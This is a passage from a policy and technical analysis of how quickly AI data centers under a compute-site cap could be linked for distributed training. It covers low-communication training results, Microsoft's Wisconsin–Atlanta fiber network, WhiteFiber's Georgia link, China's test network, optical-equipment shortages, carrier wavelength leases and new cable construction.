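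*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, gives the capacity as 2 to 5 Gbit/s. It describes this as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centers, without new custom networks. This capacity is well below the MIRI draft's threshold of 25 Gbit/s, so only the draft's condition without a minimum speed would cover such a run.

The Covenant run was larger and looks more like a group of small capped sites. Lidin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, using volunteers' machines connected over the ordinary internet. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, with an average of 17. Each had at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, and eight B200s have slightly more computing power than 16 H100s. The participants alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates, which took an average of 70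 seconds. An earlier internet run, INTELLECT-1, needed more than 8 minutes per exchange for a model a seventh of the size.

The reported connection speeds, 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, don't fit the rest of the account. With the compression that Lidin and colleagues describe, one update is about 16 gigabits, and each participant had to download updates from up to 19 others. Downloading 19 updates in 70 seconds takes more than 4 Gbit/s. The reported figures may actually be in megabytes per second, or may be speeds per chip. In either case, one 400 Gbit/s wavelength could have carried the traffic of dozens of participants.

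The finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had nearly twice as much training data. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B, 80.6 to 84.3. The two models were trained on different data with different methods, so the scores can't isolate the effect of rare synchronization, but they do show that it caused no severe defect in a model of this size.

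The run also gives a rough check on the training times estimated for small capped sites. It used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under half the limit in the MIRI draft. The batch sizes imply about 5,500 rounds, or some 80 days. At that pace, 10²⁴ FLOP would have taken nearly six months, compared with the estimated five weeks. Waiting for exchanges took up only about 5 percent of the time, so most of the difference comes from the chips doing far less arithmetic per second than the estimate assumes. Five weeks is better read as the fastest a skilled team could go than as what a first attempt would achieve.

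### Work that needs even less exchange

All of this concerns pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text. Developers now also spend a great deal of computing on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Writing the attempts takes most of the computing, and the sites that do it only need to receive a recent copy of the model and send back text. They don't have to exchange gradients.

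Text is very small compared with a model. A billion tokens at 4 bytes each come to 32 gigabits, which is 1/500 the size of one copy of a trillion-parameter model. Model copies make up more of the traffic, but they travel in only one direction and can arrive late. Epoch AI explains that the attempts can come from a version of the model that is 2 to 5 updates old, so the sites can keep writing them while the next version is being sent.

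Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with more than 800 machines. The machines that wrote attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. If that ratio held for capped sites, one site could do all the updating while four others wrote attempts, and the five would never have to synchronize.

Generating synthetic data, which is text that one model produces to train another, needs even less bandwidth. The generating model does not change during the work, so each site needs one copy at the start and afterward only sends its output, which almost any connection could carry. A party would still need a pretrained model, and pretraining it on one capped site might take too long. Linking therefore matters most for pretraining, and less for a party that already has a strong model.

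### The gap to the frontier

The largest controlled comparisons of rare synchronization and ordinary training stop at about 10 billion parameters. The Covenant model is seven times larger, but no matching model was trained the ordinary way for comparison, and it used about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4. The four-wavelength example assumes a trillion parameters and 100 local steps, a combination that no public experiment has come near. Charles and colleagues tried up to 300 local steps and found that larger models suffered less from long gaps, which is a reason for optimism. Their simulator estimates that a model with 405 billion parameters and 26-second steps would need a 34 Gbit/s link if the sites synchronize every 100 steps and spend 95 percent of their time computing. But the simulator covers only training speed, not the quality of the resulting model.

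Mixture-of-experts models, which dominate the frontier, have had less testing. Douillard and colleagues trained two and got results close to ordinary training, but the larger used only 3.8 billion parameters per token. Epoch AI says many bandwidth-saving techniques have not been tested at scale or in combination, and it expects some to fail. It still concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible, because there are so many techniques to try.

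Epoch AI doubts that internet projects will collect enough chips. The projects' largest training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, and at those rates they would catch up in five and a half years. To judge how long this growth could last, Epoch AI looked at two other networks that pooled many owners' machines. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could at its peak have performed a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that internet training could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

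That forecast is less reassuring about a site cap than it sounds, because volunteer projects are held back by a shortage of chips, which a state or company with many capped sites already owns. Such an owner also controls all of its sites and can give them identical hardware, so it avoids most of the problems volunteer networks have with unreliable machines and untrustworthy participants. Only the bandwidth part of Epoch AI's analysis applies to it, and Epoch AI is optimistic that bandwidth will let training go much further. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds by simulation that networks of smaller clusters can exceed limits placed on single clusters.

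### When waiting for fiber stops making sense

A party that needs only four wavelengths, or one, can order them from a carrier instead of building a cable. If a few gigabits per second are enough, its sites may already have the connection, in which case linking them takes almost no time.

Rare synchronization makes training somewhat longer, but the published losses suggest that waiting long for a thicker link would rarely save time. With two sites, the 2 percent overhead in the four-wavelength example would stretch a 100-day run to 102 days. With four sites, each link would carry 50 percent more data, and making up the loss in quality would take about 6 percent more computing, so the run would take roughly 109 days. To be worth waiting for, more fiber would have to arrive within about two days in the first case and nine in the second.

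With dozens of sites, the penalty could grow to weeks or months, and a thicker link would be worth a longer wait. It would also be worth the wait for a party that does not trust these methods with a model a hundred times larger than any in the controlled tests. That party might prefer to synchronize after every batch, as companies already do between buildings. How soon it could link its sites would then depend on how quickly it could get whole fiber pairs.

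## Microsoft's Wisconsin–Atlanta network: lighting fiber that already exists

The quickest way to get whole fiber pairs is usually to add equipment to fiber already in the ground. Microsoft did this for part of the network that joins its two Fairwater data centers, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta. The sites are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Microsoft explains in *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that it spread the work over distant places because of where it could get land and power. It intended the two sites to work together from the start. Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Microsoft, describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

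Microsoft calls the connection its AI WAN, a wide area network that carries only AI traffic. The company says it has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber for this network, which increased its overall mileage by more than 25 percent in one year. Some of the fiber is newly built, and the rest is fiber Microsoft acquired years ago and has repurposed.

### Fiber miles and route miles

The 120,000 miles are fiber miles, which count every strand separately, while route miles measure the path on the ground. A mile of cable with 100 fibers inside is one route mile and 100 fiber miles, so the trenches are far shorter than 120,000 miles.

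If all 120,000 fiber miles lay along a single 700-mile route, that route would have about 170 fibers, or 85 pairs. The real number between Wisconsin and Atlanta must be lower, because the network also reaches older Microsoft supercomputers, and the company is extending it to sites under construction. If the same fiber were spread evenly over 7,000 route miles, for example, each route would have eight pairs. Eight pairs could carry about 410 terabits per second, six times what two sites need to train a 1-trillion-parameter model while synchronizing after every batch.

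Microsoft's accounts differ on how much of the fiber is new. In *Infinite scale*, Microsoft executive vice president Scott Guthrie writes that the company "delivered over 120,000 new fiber miles" across the United States in a year. Both accounts can be true if Guthrie means fiber that is new to the network. The difference affects linking time because building a route requires permits and digging, while repurposing one mostly requires installing equipment. Microsoft does not say how much of the fiber it built and how much it repurposed.

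### What was running when

The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. The following month Microsoft announced that the Fairwater data centers were directly connected, but the Wisconsin site was still unfinished. Microsoft had said in *Made in Wisconsin* that the site would come online in early 2026.

On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Microsoft again told investors that it had connected both sites through the AI WAN. The Wisconsin equipment started up a few months later. Microsoft's *Update on our investigation of humming sound at our Mount Pleasant datacenter* (2026), an April 15 notice to neighbors, places the first startup work in the preceding weeks. In April, Microsoft also told investors that the site had come online six weeks early, and on June 23 Microsoft (2026) said it was fully operational.

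So the link seems to have been ready before one of the two sites could use it. The November announcement can't have described a large training run across the two Fairwater sites, though Atlanta may have worked with older sites by then. Once Wisconsin's chips were running, linking the sites took almost no additional time, because Microsoft had done the slow work during construction. A party under a site cap could do the same by ordering its links at the same time as its sites.

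A training run that used both sites fully would have 58 percent more computing power than one that used Atlanta alone. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) puts Atlanta at the equivalent of 769,000 H100s, with 636 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts Wisconsin at 446,000 H100 equivalents and 369 megawatts. Epoch AI expects Wisconsin to grow about tenfold by the second quarter of 2028, and the link would then join two sites of very different sizes.

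### What Microsoft has not disclosed

Microsoft has not published the link's capacity, route, number of fiber pairs, or start and end dates for the work, so this case can't show how long the linking took. It does show how quickly the company as a whole adds fiber. Two pairs over 700 miles would use 2,800 fiber miles, a little over 2 percent of what Microsoft says it delivered in a year. Such a link is a small project for Microsoft, though it still has to go through every step.

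Microsoft also has not named a model that it trained across both sites. It says linked sites can finish jobs in weeks instead of several months and the design supports models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, but it reports no measured run. The method used for two sites and a trillion parameters gives a rough check on the parameter claim. At 100 trillion parameters, if all computing stopped for 0.24 seconds during each exchange, the link would need about 6,700 terabits per second, or about 130 fiber pairs. That is more than the network could have on this route even if all its fiber were there. If the exchange overlapped completely with a 4.8-second batch, seven pairs would be enough. Microsoft's claim is therefore believable only if the sites keep computing during the exchange, take longer over each batch, or synchronize less often.

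It is also unclear which work Microsoft divides between the sites. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its Azure cloud business, describes ordinary data parallelism and says the company needs to be able to train across regions. But Data Center Frontier expects pretraining to usually stay at one site, while others handle reinforcement learning, synthetic data and evaluation. That arrangement would need much less link capacity. Data Center Frontier gives no source for this expectation and produced parts of the article with GPT-5, so Russinovich's account deserves more weight.

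### How engineers light a dark route

Engineers "light" a fiber by attaching the equipment that sends signals through it. The work has six main parts, some of which can overlap.

**Rights to the fiber.** Anyone who owns suitable fiber can start at once, as Microsoft could with the fiber it had acquired years earlier. Others have to buy or lease strands, and a long route may require agreements with several owners.

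**Testing.** Engineers send pulses of light down each strand and time the reflections to find breaks, bad joints and stretches that lose too much light. Older fiber is not necessarily a problem. MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies* reports that China Telecom sent 800 Gbit/s per wavelength over 120 km of installed G.652 fiber, a common type, using both the C and L transmission bands.

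A link shorter than about 100 km may need no amplifier huts, while a straight 1,100 km route would need them at 11 to 18 places. Huts that already exist may not have enough space and power.

*Optimizing Optical Architectures for Cloud and AI Networks* (Xenos, 2026) shows how quickly that space can run out. Helen Xenos works for Ciena, a large American maker of optical equipment, and gave the talk for the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecom agency. She describes a real AI connection with hundreds of fiber pairs, each carrying 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s. With conventional equipment, a hut holds amplifiers for 16 pairs, and a network of 20 petabits per second would need 22 huts. The same network would need only one hut with Ciena's new Hyper-Rail system.

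The figure of 22 huts must be for each amplifier location, because 22 huts hold amplifiers for about 350 fiber pairs, close to the 390 or so needed to carry 20 petabits per second. At that ratio, the 120 pairs in Epoch AI's plan would need eight huts at each location, or 88 to 144 along a 1,100 km route. The two pairs for a trillion-parameter model need only half a rack at each location. A party with spare room in its huts could therefore add a small link without building anything, but a very large link might require new huts even on a route with plenty of dark fiber.

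Hyper-Rail would remove much of that construction, but not right away. On June 4, 2026, Ciena (2026) announced the first order for a system of this type, from one of the largest cloud companies, and said the rollout would start during 2027. At least seven months will therefore pass between the announcement and the first installations. Later orders for a proven product might move faster.

**Transponders or pluggable optics.** Xenos counts 128 modules to fill one fiber pair with 800 Gbit/s channels, or 256 at 400 Gbit/s for the same total capacity. Slower channels generally travel farther, so a long route may need up to twice as many modules as a short one.

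The labor depends on the size of the link. If a technician takes ten minutes to install and check each module, the 168 modules needed to train a trillion-parameter model across two sites would take 28 hours of work. Filling 200 fiber pairs would take 25,600 modules and more than 4,000 hours, or about 53 working days for a team of ten. Xenos gives no time estimate but also says that lighting tens or hundreds of fibers one wavelength at a time becomes complicated. To address this, Ciena proposes a transponder that lights an entire fiber at once.

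Shorter links can also need fewer fibers. For distances of around 100 km, Ciena offers transponders that put 48 channels of 1.6 terabits per second on one fiber pair, or 76.8 terabits per second in total. A trillion-parameter model needs 67 terabits per second, so one pair would be enough instead of two.

**Switches.** The sites also need switches that can handle the delay between them. When a link is overloaded, the receiving side signals the senders to slow down, but data keeps arriving until they react. Switches built for a single building have too little memory to hold that data. In *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment*, Haim describes special switches with large memories at the edge of each site. At 136 terabits per second and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, about 15 gigabytes can arrive before the senders react. At the same speed over 1,100 km, where the round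 trip takes at least 11 milliseconds, nearly 190 gigabytes would arrive. If the switches can't hold the excess, they drop packets, which Li and colleagues found can slow training considerably.

**Commissioning.** Before trying a training job, engineers turn on the amplifiers, balance the strength of the wavelengths and run test traffic to count errors. A fault on a long route can mean sending a crew to a remote hut, whereas a short link has all its equipment at its two ends.

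The next table compares the steps for the two distances. The few clues about timing come from Microsoft, Ciena and WhiteFiber, a company with a link in Georgia.

| Step | Up to about 100 km | About 1,100 km | Evidence on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Often one owner | Possibly several owners | No wait for fiber that the party already owns |
| Testing | One or two stretches | 12 to 19 stretches | None given |
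| Amplifiers | Often none between sites | 11 to 18 locations | Seven months or more from first Hyper-Rail order to rollout |
| Optics | 128 modules per full pair | 128 to 256 per full pair | Depends on supply |
| Switches | Large memory | About 12 times as much memory | Depends on supply |
| Commissioning | Work at two ends | Work at two ends and every hut | "Months" for WhiteFiber, including design |

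### A short link in Georgia

WhiteFiber, which rents out AI computing, has joined two data centers in Georgia over 83 km of dark fiber, according to *Scale-across AI* (2026), a case study by DriveNets, which supplied the switches. WhiteFiber is much smaller than Microsoft, so its link is better evidence of what a party without a national network could do.

WhiteFiber (2026) reported a test at 111.2 terabits per second and called it the result of "months of precise, disciplined engineering". The company does not say when the work began or how many months it took. When it announced the test in a July 9 press release, it was aiming for a commercial launch by the end of September. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reported the launch on October 6, by which time the capacity had grown to 136 terabits per second.

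The almost three months between the test announcement and the launch don't count as linking time, because the link already worked in July. WhiteFiber still had to turn it into a product that customers would pay for, but a party in a hurry to train one model could have started then. The months of engineering before July are closer to the time it would take to link capped sites. They included designing a system that WhiteFiber had not built before, so a second link of the same kind should take less time if the parts are available.

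The link runs over 12 strands (six pairs) of fiber from the carrier Zayo. If its capacity is divided equally, each pair has just under 23 terabits per second in each direction. A pair can carry 51.2 terabits per second with both transmission bands in use, so Microsoft could probably more than double the link's capacity without more fiber. The link already has twice the capacity that two sites need to train a trillion-parameter model with synchronization after every batch.

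Signals take 0.9 milliseconds for the round trip, and light needs 0.83 milliseconds to travel through 83 km of fiber and back, so 83 km must be close to the length of the fiber. The straight-line distance between the data centers is probably shorter, and a distance rule would need to specify which of the two it uses.

How well the sites train together is less certain. Haim, who works in marketing at DriveNets, writes that training ran at close to the speed of a single site, both for pretraining and for methods that require more communication. He doesn't give the number of chips or the model's size. The result is plausible given NVIDIA's small loss of speed over a much longer distance, but the account isn't detailed enough to serve as separate evidence.

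### China's test network and its carriers

China has a state-built network, the China Environment for Network Innovation, also known as the Future Network Test Facility. Xinhua's *China innovates network technology, achieving efficient data transmission* (2025) reports that the facility passed its national acceptance review in December 2025 after more than ten years of construction. It reaches 40 cities over 55,000 km of optical lines. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) published the same account. Tom's Hardware describes the facility as an experimental research network whose first demonstrations focused on moving data.

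Its best-known test moved 72 terabytes from a radio telescope in Guizhou to a university in Hubei in 1.6 hours. Xinhua says this would have taken 699 days over the traditional internet, but that assumes a connection of under 10 Mbit/s, slower than many home connections. The test averaged 100 Gbit/s, a quarter of what one ordinary 400 Gbit/s wavelength carries.

Reports about AI training on the network are harder to assess. Liu Yunjie, who directs the project, told Xinhua that training a model with around 100 billion parameters across locations takes more than 500,000 rounds, each taking about 16 seconds on this network. Sending 100 billion 16-bit values at 100 Gbit/s takes exactly 16 seconds, so he may have calculated how long one exchange lasts rather than measured it in a finished run.

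Liu also told the state-run Science and Technology Daily that joined computing centers are 98 percent as efficient as a single center, according to Gizmodo (2025). If the 16 seconds is the time for one exchange and the chips wait during it, each round would have to last about 800 seconds to keep the loss to 2 percent, and 500,000 rounds would take more than 12 years. Both statements can be true if the sites compute during the exchange, but neither comes with a description of the experiment. Official reports establish that the network exists and can move data quickly, but not that anyone has trained a large model on it.

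China Telecom's trials are better evidence. Its 120 km test trained a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3, on 1,024 chips and reached over 95 percent of the efficiency of training at one site. Developing Telecoms reports another trial with a 177-billion-parameter model and sites 500 km apart. These runs are small by 2026 standards, but they used a carrier's network rather than just a simulation.

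The decade China spent on its test facility is a poor guide to how long linking takes, because much of that work went into new network designs, standards and patents. It matters more for a site cap that the government now has lines in 40 cities, besides the far larger networks of its state-owned carriers. It could presumably assign some of that fiber to AI sites without the negotiations a private company would face. The remaining delay would come from installing equipment, and there would be no such delay where enough capacity was already lit.

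### When equipment sets the pace

Fiber in the ground can't carry data without optics and amplifiers, and in 2026 both are hard to get in quantity. Ciena's backlog of unfilled orders rose by more than $600 million in one quarter, to $7.7 billion in its June report. A quarter later, the company expected to end its 2026 fiscal year with a backlog of more than $10 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Ciena’s biggest problem is keeping up with the demand* (2026).

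Ciena expects revenue of at least $8.3 billion in fiscal 2027. At that rate, a backlog of $10 billion amounts to more than 14 months of sales. A new customer would not necessarily wait that long, because some orders cover multi-year projects and customers have made commitments through 2029, so part of the backlog is equipment they don't want yet. But Ciena's managers say supply is not keeping up with demand. They are raising prices, by percentages as high as the low twenties for some products, and chief financial officer Marc Graff expects a "multi-year journey" before supply and demand are back in balance.

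How much this would delay a party depends mostly on the size of its link. A supplier could probably find the 168 modules needed to train a trillion-parameter model across two sites if the customer was willing to pay, and a large cloud company might already have them in stock. The 25,600 modules for 200 full fiber pairs are about an eighth of what Cignal AI expects the industry to ship in 2026. An order that large would compete with orders from the biggest cloud companies, two of which each account for more than 10 percent of Ciena's revenue. It would also be much easier for others to notice than the smaller order.

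The shortage therefore favors owners of large networks, who have supply contracts, spare parts and equipment they could move from other routes. A newcomer with good fiber but no equipment might wait many months for a large link. Treaty drafters should not count on this delay lasting, because Ciena and its suppliers are investing to end it, and newer designs need fewer huts and less labor for the same capacity. New cable is also scarce, which makes existing fiber more valuable, but only to a party with the optics to use it. A party without optics can still buy wavelengths from carriers that have already installed equipment along their routes.

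## Leasing wavelengths from Lumen and Zayo

A leased wavelength usually carries 100 or 400 Gbit/s between two buildings, and the customer pays for it monthly. The carrier owns and maintains the fiber, the amplifiers and the long-distance transponders. The customer connects its own equipment to a port at each end. A party that leases a wavelength to link two capped sites avoids most of the work of lighting a dark route.

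An order for leased wavelengths would not stand out. According to *400G*, a TeleGeography market review (Schult, 2026), all but the very largest users of capacity lease wavelengths. Even operators that build their own networks typically start with leased 400 Gbit/s channels. If they grow enough, they later buy fiber pairs or spectrum, which is a share of one fiber's wavelengths that the buyer lights with its own equipment.

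### Why some orders take a day and others two months

Most of the wait for a wavelength is for equipment. Greg Ortyl, who runs the US carrier Uniti Wholesale, says his company used to buy and install optics only after a customer ordered. Lumen, one of the largest US carriers, says customers can wait months, and also blames slow price quotes and custom engineering. A carrier can do all this in advance on its busiest routes and leave the channels idle until a customer wants them.

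Zayo, another large US carrier, began selling idle channels in 2023 under the name Waves on Demand. Fierce Network's *Zayo slashes time to turn up bandwidth with Waves on Demand* quotes product manager Chaz Kramer as promising delivery "within hours if not minutes". Kramer put the industry's normal time at 45 to 60 days and said supply shortages had lengthened it. The service started on eight routes, mostly at 100 Gbit/s. By July 2024, Zayo offered it on ten routes, with delivery in 24 hours. In Europe, Zayo offered delivery in five working days in 2024.

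Lumen followed in September 2025 with RapidRoutes, which promises 100 or 400 Gbit/s within 20 business days. Lumen's *Power Your Data Movement with Confidence* lists the conditions. The 20 days start when Lumen receives the signed order, and the promise covers only prepared routes between selected sites on its own network. If Lumen is late, the customer gets a credit of 50 to 100 percent of one month's charge, which gives Lumen a reason to deliver on time but doesn't guarantee a date.

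Two other carriers have given delivery times for 2026. Uniti Wholesale promises three weeks or less on 40 long-distance routes and plans to add 15 more in the second quarter. Cogent was quoting about 30 days at 1,107 locations, according to Lightwave's *Cogent sets focus on capturing 25% of the North American long-haul optical*.

| Offer | Delivery time | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Normal time in 2023, according to Zayo | 45 to 60 days | Orders in general |
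| Zayo, 2023 and 2024 | 24 hours or less | Eight routes, later ten |
| Lumen, from September 2025 | 20 business days | Prepared routes between selected sites |
| Cogent, early 2026 | About 30 days | 1,107 locations |
| Uniti Wholesale, 2026 | Three weeks or less | 40 routes, 15 more planned |

These are sales offers, and carriers rarely publish actual delivery times. Uniti Wholesale (2026) reported in May that it had delivered some circuits in 14 days, but it didn't say how many.

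Distance has almost no effect on these delivery times. In 2023, Zayo promised delivery within a day both between neighboring Newark and New York and between Atlanta and Dallas, more than 1,000 km apart (Telecompetitor, *Zayo Waves on Demand Service Aims for Fast Data Center Connectivity*). It could promise this on the longer route because the amplifiers along it were already running.

### What the 2026 shortage changed

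By the third quarter of 2026, major optical equipment vendors were quoting delivery dates as late as 2028, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro*, which reports figures from the market research firm Dell'Oro. Yet carriers advertised shorter delivery times for wavelengths in 2026 than were normal in 2023. They can do this because the fast offers use equipment they have already installed.

The shortage has probably widened the gap in delivery times between prepared routes and all others. Delivery on a prepared route stays fast until its idle channels sell out. On other routes, a carrier with no spare optics has to wait for vendors to supply them, and its customer could wait more than a year. No carrier has published an average delivery time for such orders in 2026. Zayo still advertises delivery in 24 hours or less on its product page, but it also says capacity constraints are intensifying across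 the industry.

Shortages on the customer's side can also delay a leased wavelength. Cogent's chief executive, Dave Schaeffer, said the company set up more wavelengths in the first quarter of 2026 than in the quarter before, but customers put off accepting them. Some lacked power in their data centers, and others were waiting for pluggable optics or AI chips. The same thing had happened in 2025, when Cogent began billing for 147 wavelengths in one quarter but had installed several hundred more, according to Lightwave's *Cogent sees a nearly 5K wavelength services customer site opportunity funnel*. A party with two working AI sites would already have the power and chips, but it would still need switches and short-range optics to connect to the carrier's ports.

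### How many wavelengths a party could get

A full fiber pair carries up to 128 wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s each. A party probably could not lease that many on one route within a month.

Zayo said in 2024 that it had just over 300 terabits per second of capacity set up in advance across its network, enough for about 750 wavelengths of 400 Gbit/s. If all of that had been spread evenly over the ten Waves on Demand routes, each would have had 75 wavelengths. Lumen's capacity looks more thinly spread. It announced 1.26 "petabytes" of new capacity, presumably meaning petabits per second, at more than 300 locations, an average of about ten 400 Gbit/s wavelengths per location.

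Cogent had 2,263 wavelength connections at the end of March 2026, about 200 more than three months earlier, and most of its sales were at 100 Gbit/s. An order for 128 connections at 400 Gbit/s on one route would equal nearly two-thirds of that quarter's growth. A carrier filling the order from scratch would need 256 long-distance modules, and it might prefer to lease the customer a dark fiber pair.

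Much smaller orders are routine. In May 2026, Uniti Wholesale announced a new customer for eight 400 Gbit/s circuits. If all eight ran between the same two sites, they would carry 3.2 Tbit/s, enough to exchange the 16 terabits of gradients for a trillion-parameter model in 5 seconds. In the 100-day run worked out earlier for two sites and a model of this size, each batch takes 40 seconds. If the sites synchronized after every batch and all their chips sat idle during each exchange, the run would take about 112 days. Most of the extra 12 days would disappear if the chips kept computing during the exchange, as in NVIDIA's 1,000 km test.

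The next table applies the same arithmetic to several ways of training a trillion-parameter model at two sites, assuming the chips wait during each exchange.

| How the sites synchronize | 400 Gbit/s wavelengths | Time added to the run |
|---|---|---|
| After every batch of 4.8 seconds | 168 | 5% |
| After every batch of 40 seconds | 20 | 5% |
| After every batch of 40 seconds | 8 | 12.5% |
| Every 100 steps of 5 seconds | 4 | 2% |
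| Every 100 steps of 5 seconds | 1 | 8% |

So low-communication training makes a very small lease enough, but a patient party with small sites could manage without it. The 100-day run would use roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft but only about a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

A party that needed 20 or 30 wavelengths could order them from several carriers. The largest cities usually have more than one carrier, and the small differences in delay between their routes would not matter.

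All of these offers come from North America and Europe, and supply elsewhere may be much smaller. Schult reports fewer sales of 400 Gbit/s wavelengths in Asia, and little or no demand on routes to Africa, Latin America and Oceania. A buyer there could lease four 100 Gbit/s channels in place of each 400 Gbit/s channel it wanted. Between Los Angeles and Tokyo, a 400 Gbit/s channel costs 3.9 times as much as a 100 Gbit/s channel, so leasing four of the smaller channels costs almost the same. Between Frankfurt and London the ratio is 2.6, so leasing four costs about 50% more.

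### The last stretch to the site

The fast delivery times cover service only as far as the carrier's port, which may be some distance from the AI chips. According to a footnote in Zayo's *Waves On Demand* (2023), Zayo delivers to an entry point it chooses, and the customer must arrange any cabling from there through the building. In a large commercial data center, this usually means ordering a cross connect, a cable between the carrier's equipment and the customer's.

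An AI site outside those buildings needs a connection to one of them. Lumen's *Wavelength RapidRoutes* counts more than 350 data centers in over 35 metropolitan areas. Developers often choose AI sites for their land and power, so many of these sites will not be on the list. Lumen warns of extra access charges for customers outside major data centers and its own gateways, and the prices Schult compares exclude local access. Equinix, which operates commercial data centers around the world, notes that even some commercial data centers have neither suitable equipment nor a carrier that can deliver 400 Gbit/s.

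Carriers avoid committing to dates for this part. Under its 2024 contract terms, Lumen normally lets a customer cancel without penalty if installation runs more than 30 business days late, but not where Lumen is building to a location it has never served.

Ten km of new cable would cost only about half a million dollars at the $53,000 per km that Epoch AI assumes for underground installation. But the builder still needs permits and a crew, and a short dig can easily take longer than the four weeks Lumen allows for a wavelength across several states.

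Many sites will not need to dig for new cable, because a working AI data center already has some fiber. If the existing cable has unused strands that lead to a carrier's building, the owner only has to add equipment at both ends. The party can order the wavelength and prepare both sites at the same time, so linking takes as long as the slowest of these three jobs. For two well-connected sites in the United States, that is probably about a month, or a few days on a route with idle channels. If one site needs new cable, linking takes as long as installing that cable, whether the other site is 50 km or 1,000 km away.

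### Firms and states as customers

A firm can lease a wavelength only if a carrier is willing to provide it. This is normally a weak barrier, because AI companies are among the intended customers for these products. The barrier would be stronger if an agreement required carriers to check what a link between two AI sites was for. Lumen's promotional terms already require customers to remain in good standing and let Lumen change or cancel the offer without notice.

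The firm also signs a contract, which leaves the carrier with records that could later serve as evidence. Lumen's offer requires a term of at least one year, more than three times the length of a 100-day training run. The unused months would cost little compared with the chips, so the minimum term would not deter anyone.

A state can order its carriers to hand over capacity that other customers are using. It could then take up to all the capacity already lit on the route, which is far more than the few channels a carrier keeps idle for sale. On a busy route between large cities, that could well include the equivalent of a full fiber pair. The carriers would have to reroute the existing traffic or cut it off, and some customers would notice. No carrier has published how long such a transfer takes, but it needs no new long-distance equipment, so days or weeks seem more likely than months.

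States have less power over equipment that has not been built yet. According to Dell'Oro, Ciena and the Finnish company Nokia hold over 85 percent of the market for open line systems, the amplifiers and related equipment that cloud companies buy separately from their transponders. The US government could probably push an order to the front of Ciena's queue, but most other governments would have to wait their turn or use another supplier. A state could speed up work on the last stretch of fiber by waiving permits and assigning its own crews, but the digging would still take time.

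## Laying new cable during the 2026 fiber shortage

Two sites need new cable when no existing route connects them or when every fiber on the route is in use. A long route usually takes years to build, mostly because of permits and digging. In 2026 a fiber shortage has also lengthened the wait for the cable itself, from two or three months to a year or more for some buyers.

Zayo's route from Umatilla, Oregon, through Prineville to Reno, Nevada, is unusually well documented in public records. It is 622 miles (1,001 km) long, about the distance between the two sites in NVIDIA's training test. About 194 miles of it cross California, where Zayo needed the state's permission to build and had to report its plans and progress under a federal grant.

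### The steps of a new route

A builder starts by surveying the land. According to Stantec's *Prineville to Reno Fiber Optic Network*, the engineering firm surveyed plants, wetlands, wildlife and archaeological remains along the 434-mile route and consulted Native American tribes. It counted more than 200 cultural sites. The builder also needs rights of way, which allow it to bury cable on other people's land, and separate construction permits. In California, Zayo had to get rights of way from the state highway department, the federal Bureau of Land Management, tribes and private owners.

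Crews then dig a trench, or drill sideways under obstacles such as wetlands, and lay empty plastic pipes called conduit. Later they pull the cable through. Each reel holds only a few kilometers of cable, so crews must splice the lengths together by fusing the ends of the glass fibers. Other crews build the amplifier huts (Zayo's route has 13, about one every 75 km) and connect them to power. Engineers then install equipment and test the route.

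Zayo's *Middle Mile Grant Program Bi-Annual Performance Report* (2025) gives the time the company allowed for each step in California and its progress by March 31, 2025. The progress percentages are rough because the government asked grant recipients to base them mainly on spending.

| Step | Planned time | Progress by March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | 122 days | 100% |
| Network design | 365 days | 100% |
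| Rights of way | 274 days | 100% |
| Construction permits | 365 days | 100% |
| Preparing the ground for huts | 365 days | 100% |
| Buying cable, huts and materials | 488 days | 90% |
| Building the route | 351 days | 80% |
| Installing equipment | 183 days | 0% |
| Testing | 91 days | 0% |

These steps would take about seven years if done one after another. Zayo planned to overlap them and finish testing within 18 months, by the end of 2024. Three months after that date, it had laid about 90 percent of the conduit but had not begun to install equipment. It had lost 31 working days to snow, rain and cold over the winter and another 60 to snow and waterlogged ground, which together equal half of the six-month reporting period. Rock also slowed the digging. Construction had already cost about $96,000 per km, compared with the $53,000 that Epoch AI assumes.

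### Five years from application to completion

The permit records show where most of the time went.

- **Before October 2020:** Zayo announced the route, with a large cloud company as its first customer. A second large customer bought dark fiber on it while Zayo was still developing the route.
- **October 1, 2020:** Zayo applied to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) for permission to build the California part, according to the CPUC.
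- **April 28, 2022:** Zayo asked the CPUC to exempt the project from state environmental review under a law that favored routes of this kind.
- **November 27, 2023:** The CPUC allowed construction to start on most of the California part. CPUC's *Notice To Proceed #2 (NTP-2)* (2024) followed in September 2024.
- **November 2025:** Zayo (2025) announced that the whole route was complete.

Zayo waited more than three years for permission to dig in California and then took almost two years to finish. A customer who leased dark fiber on the new route would still have had to light it.

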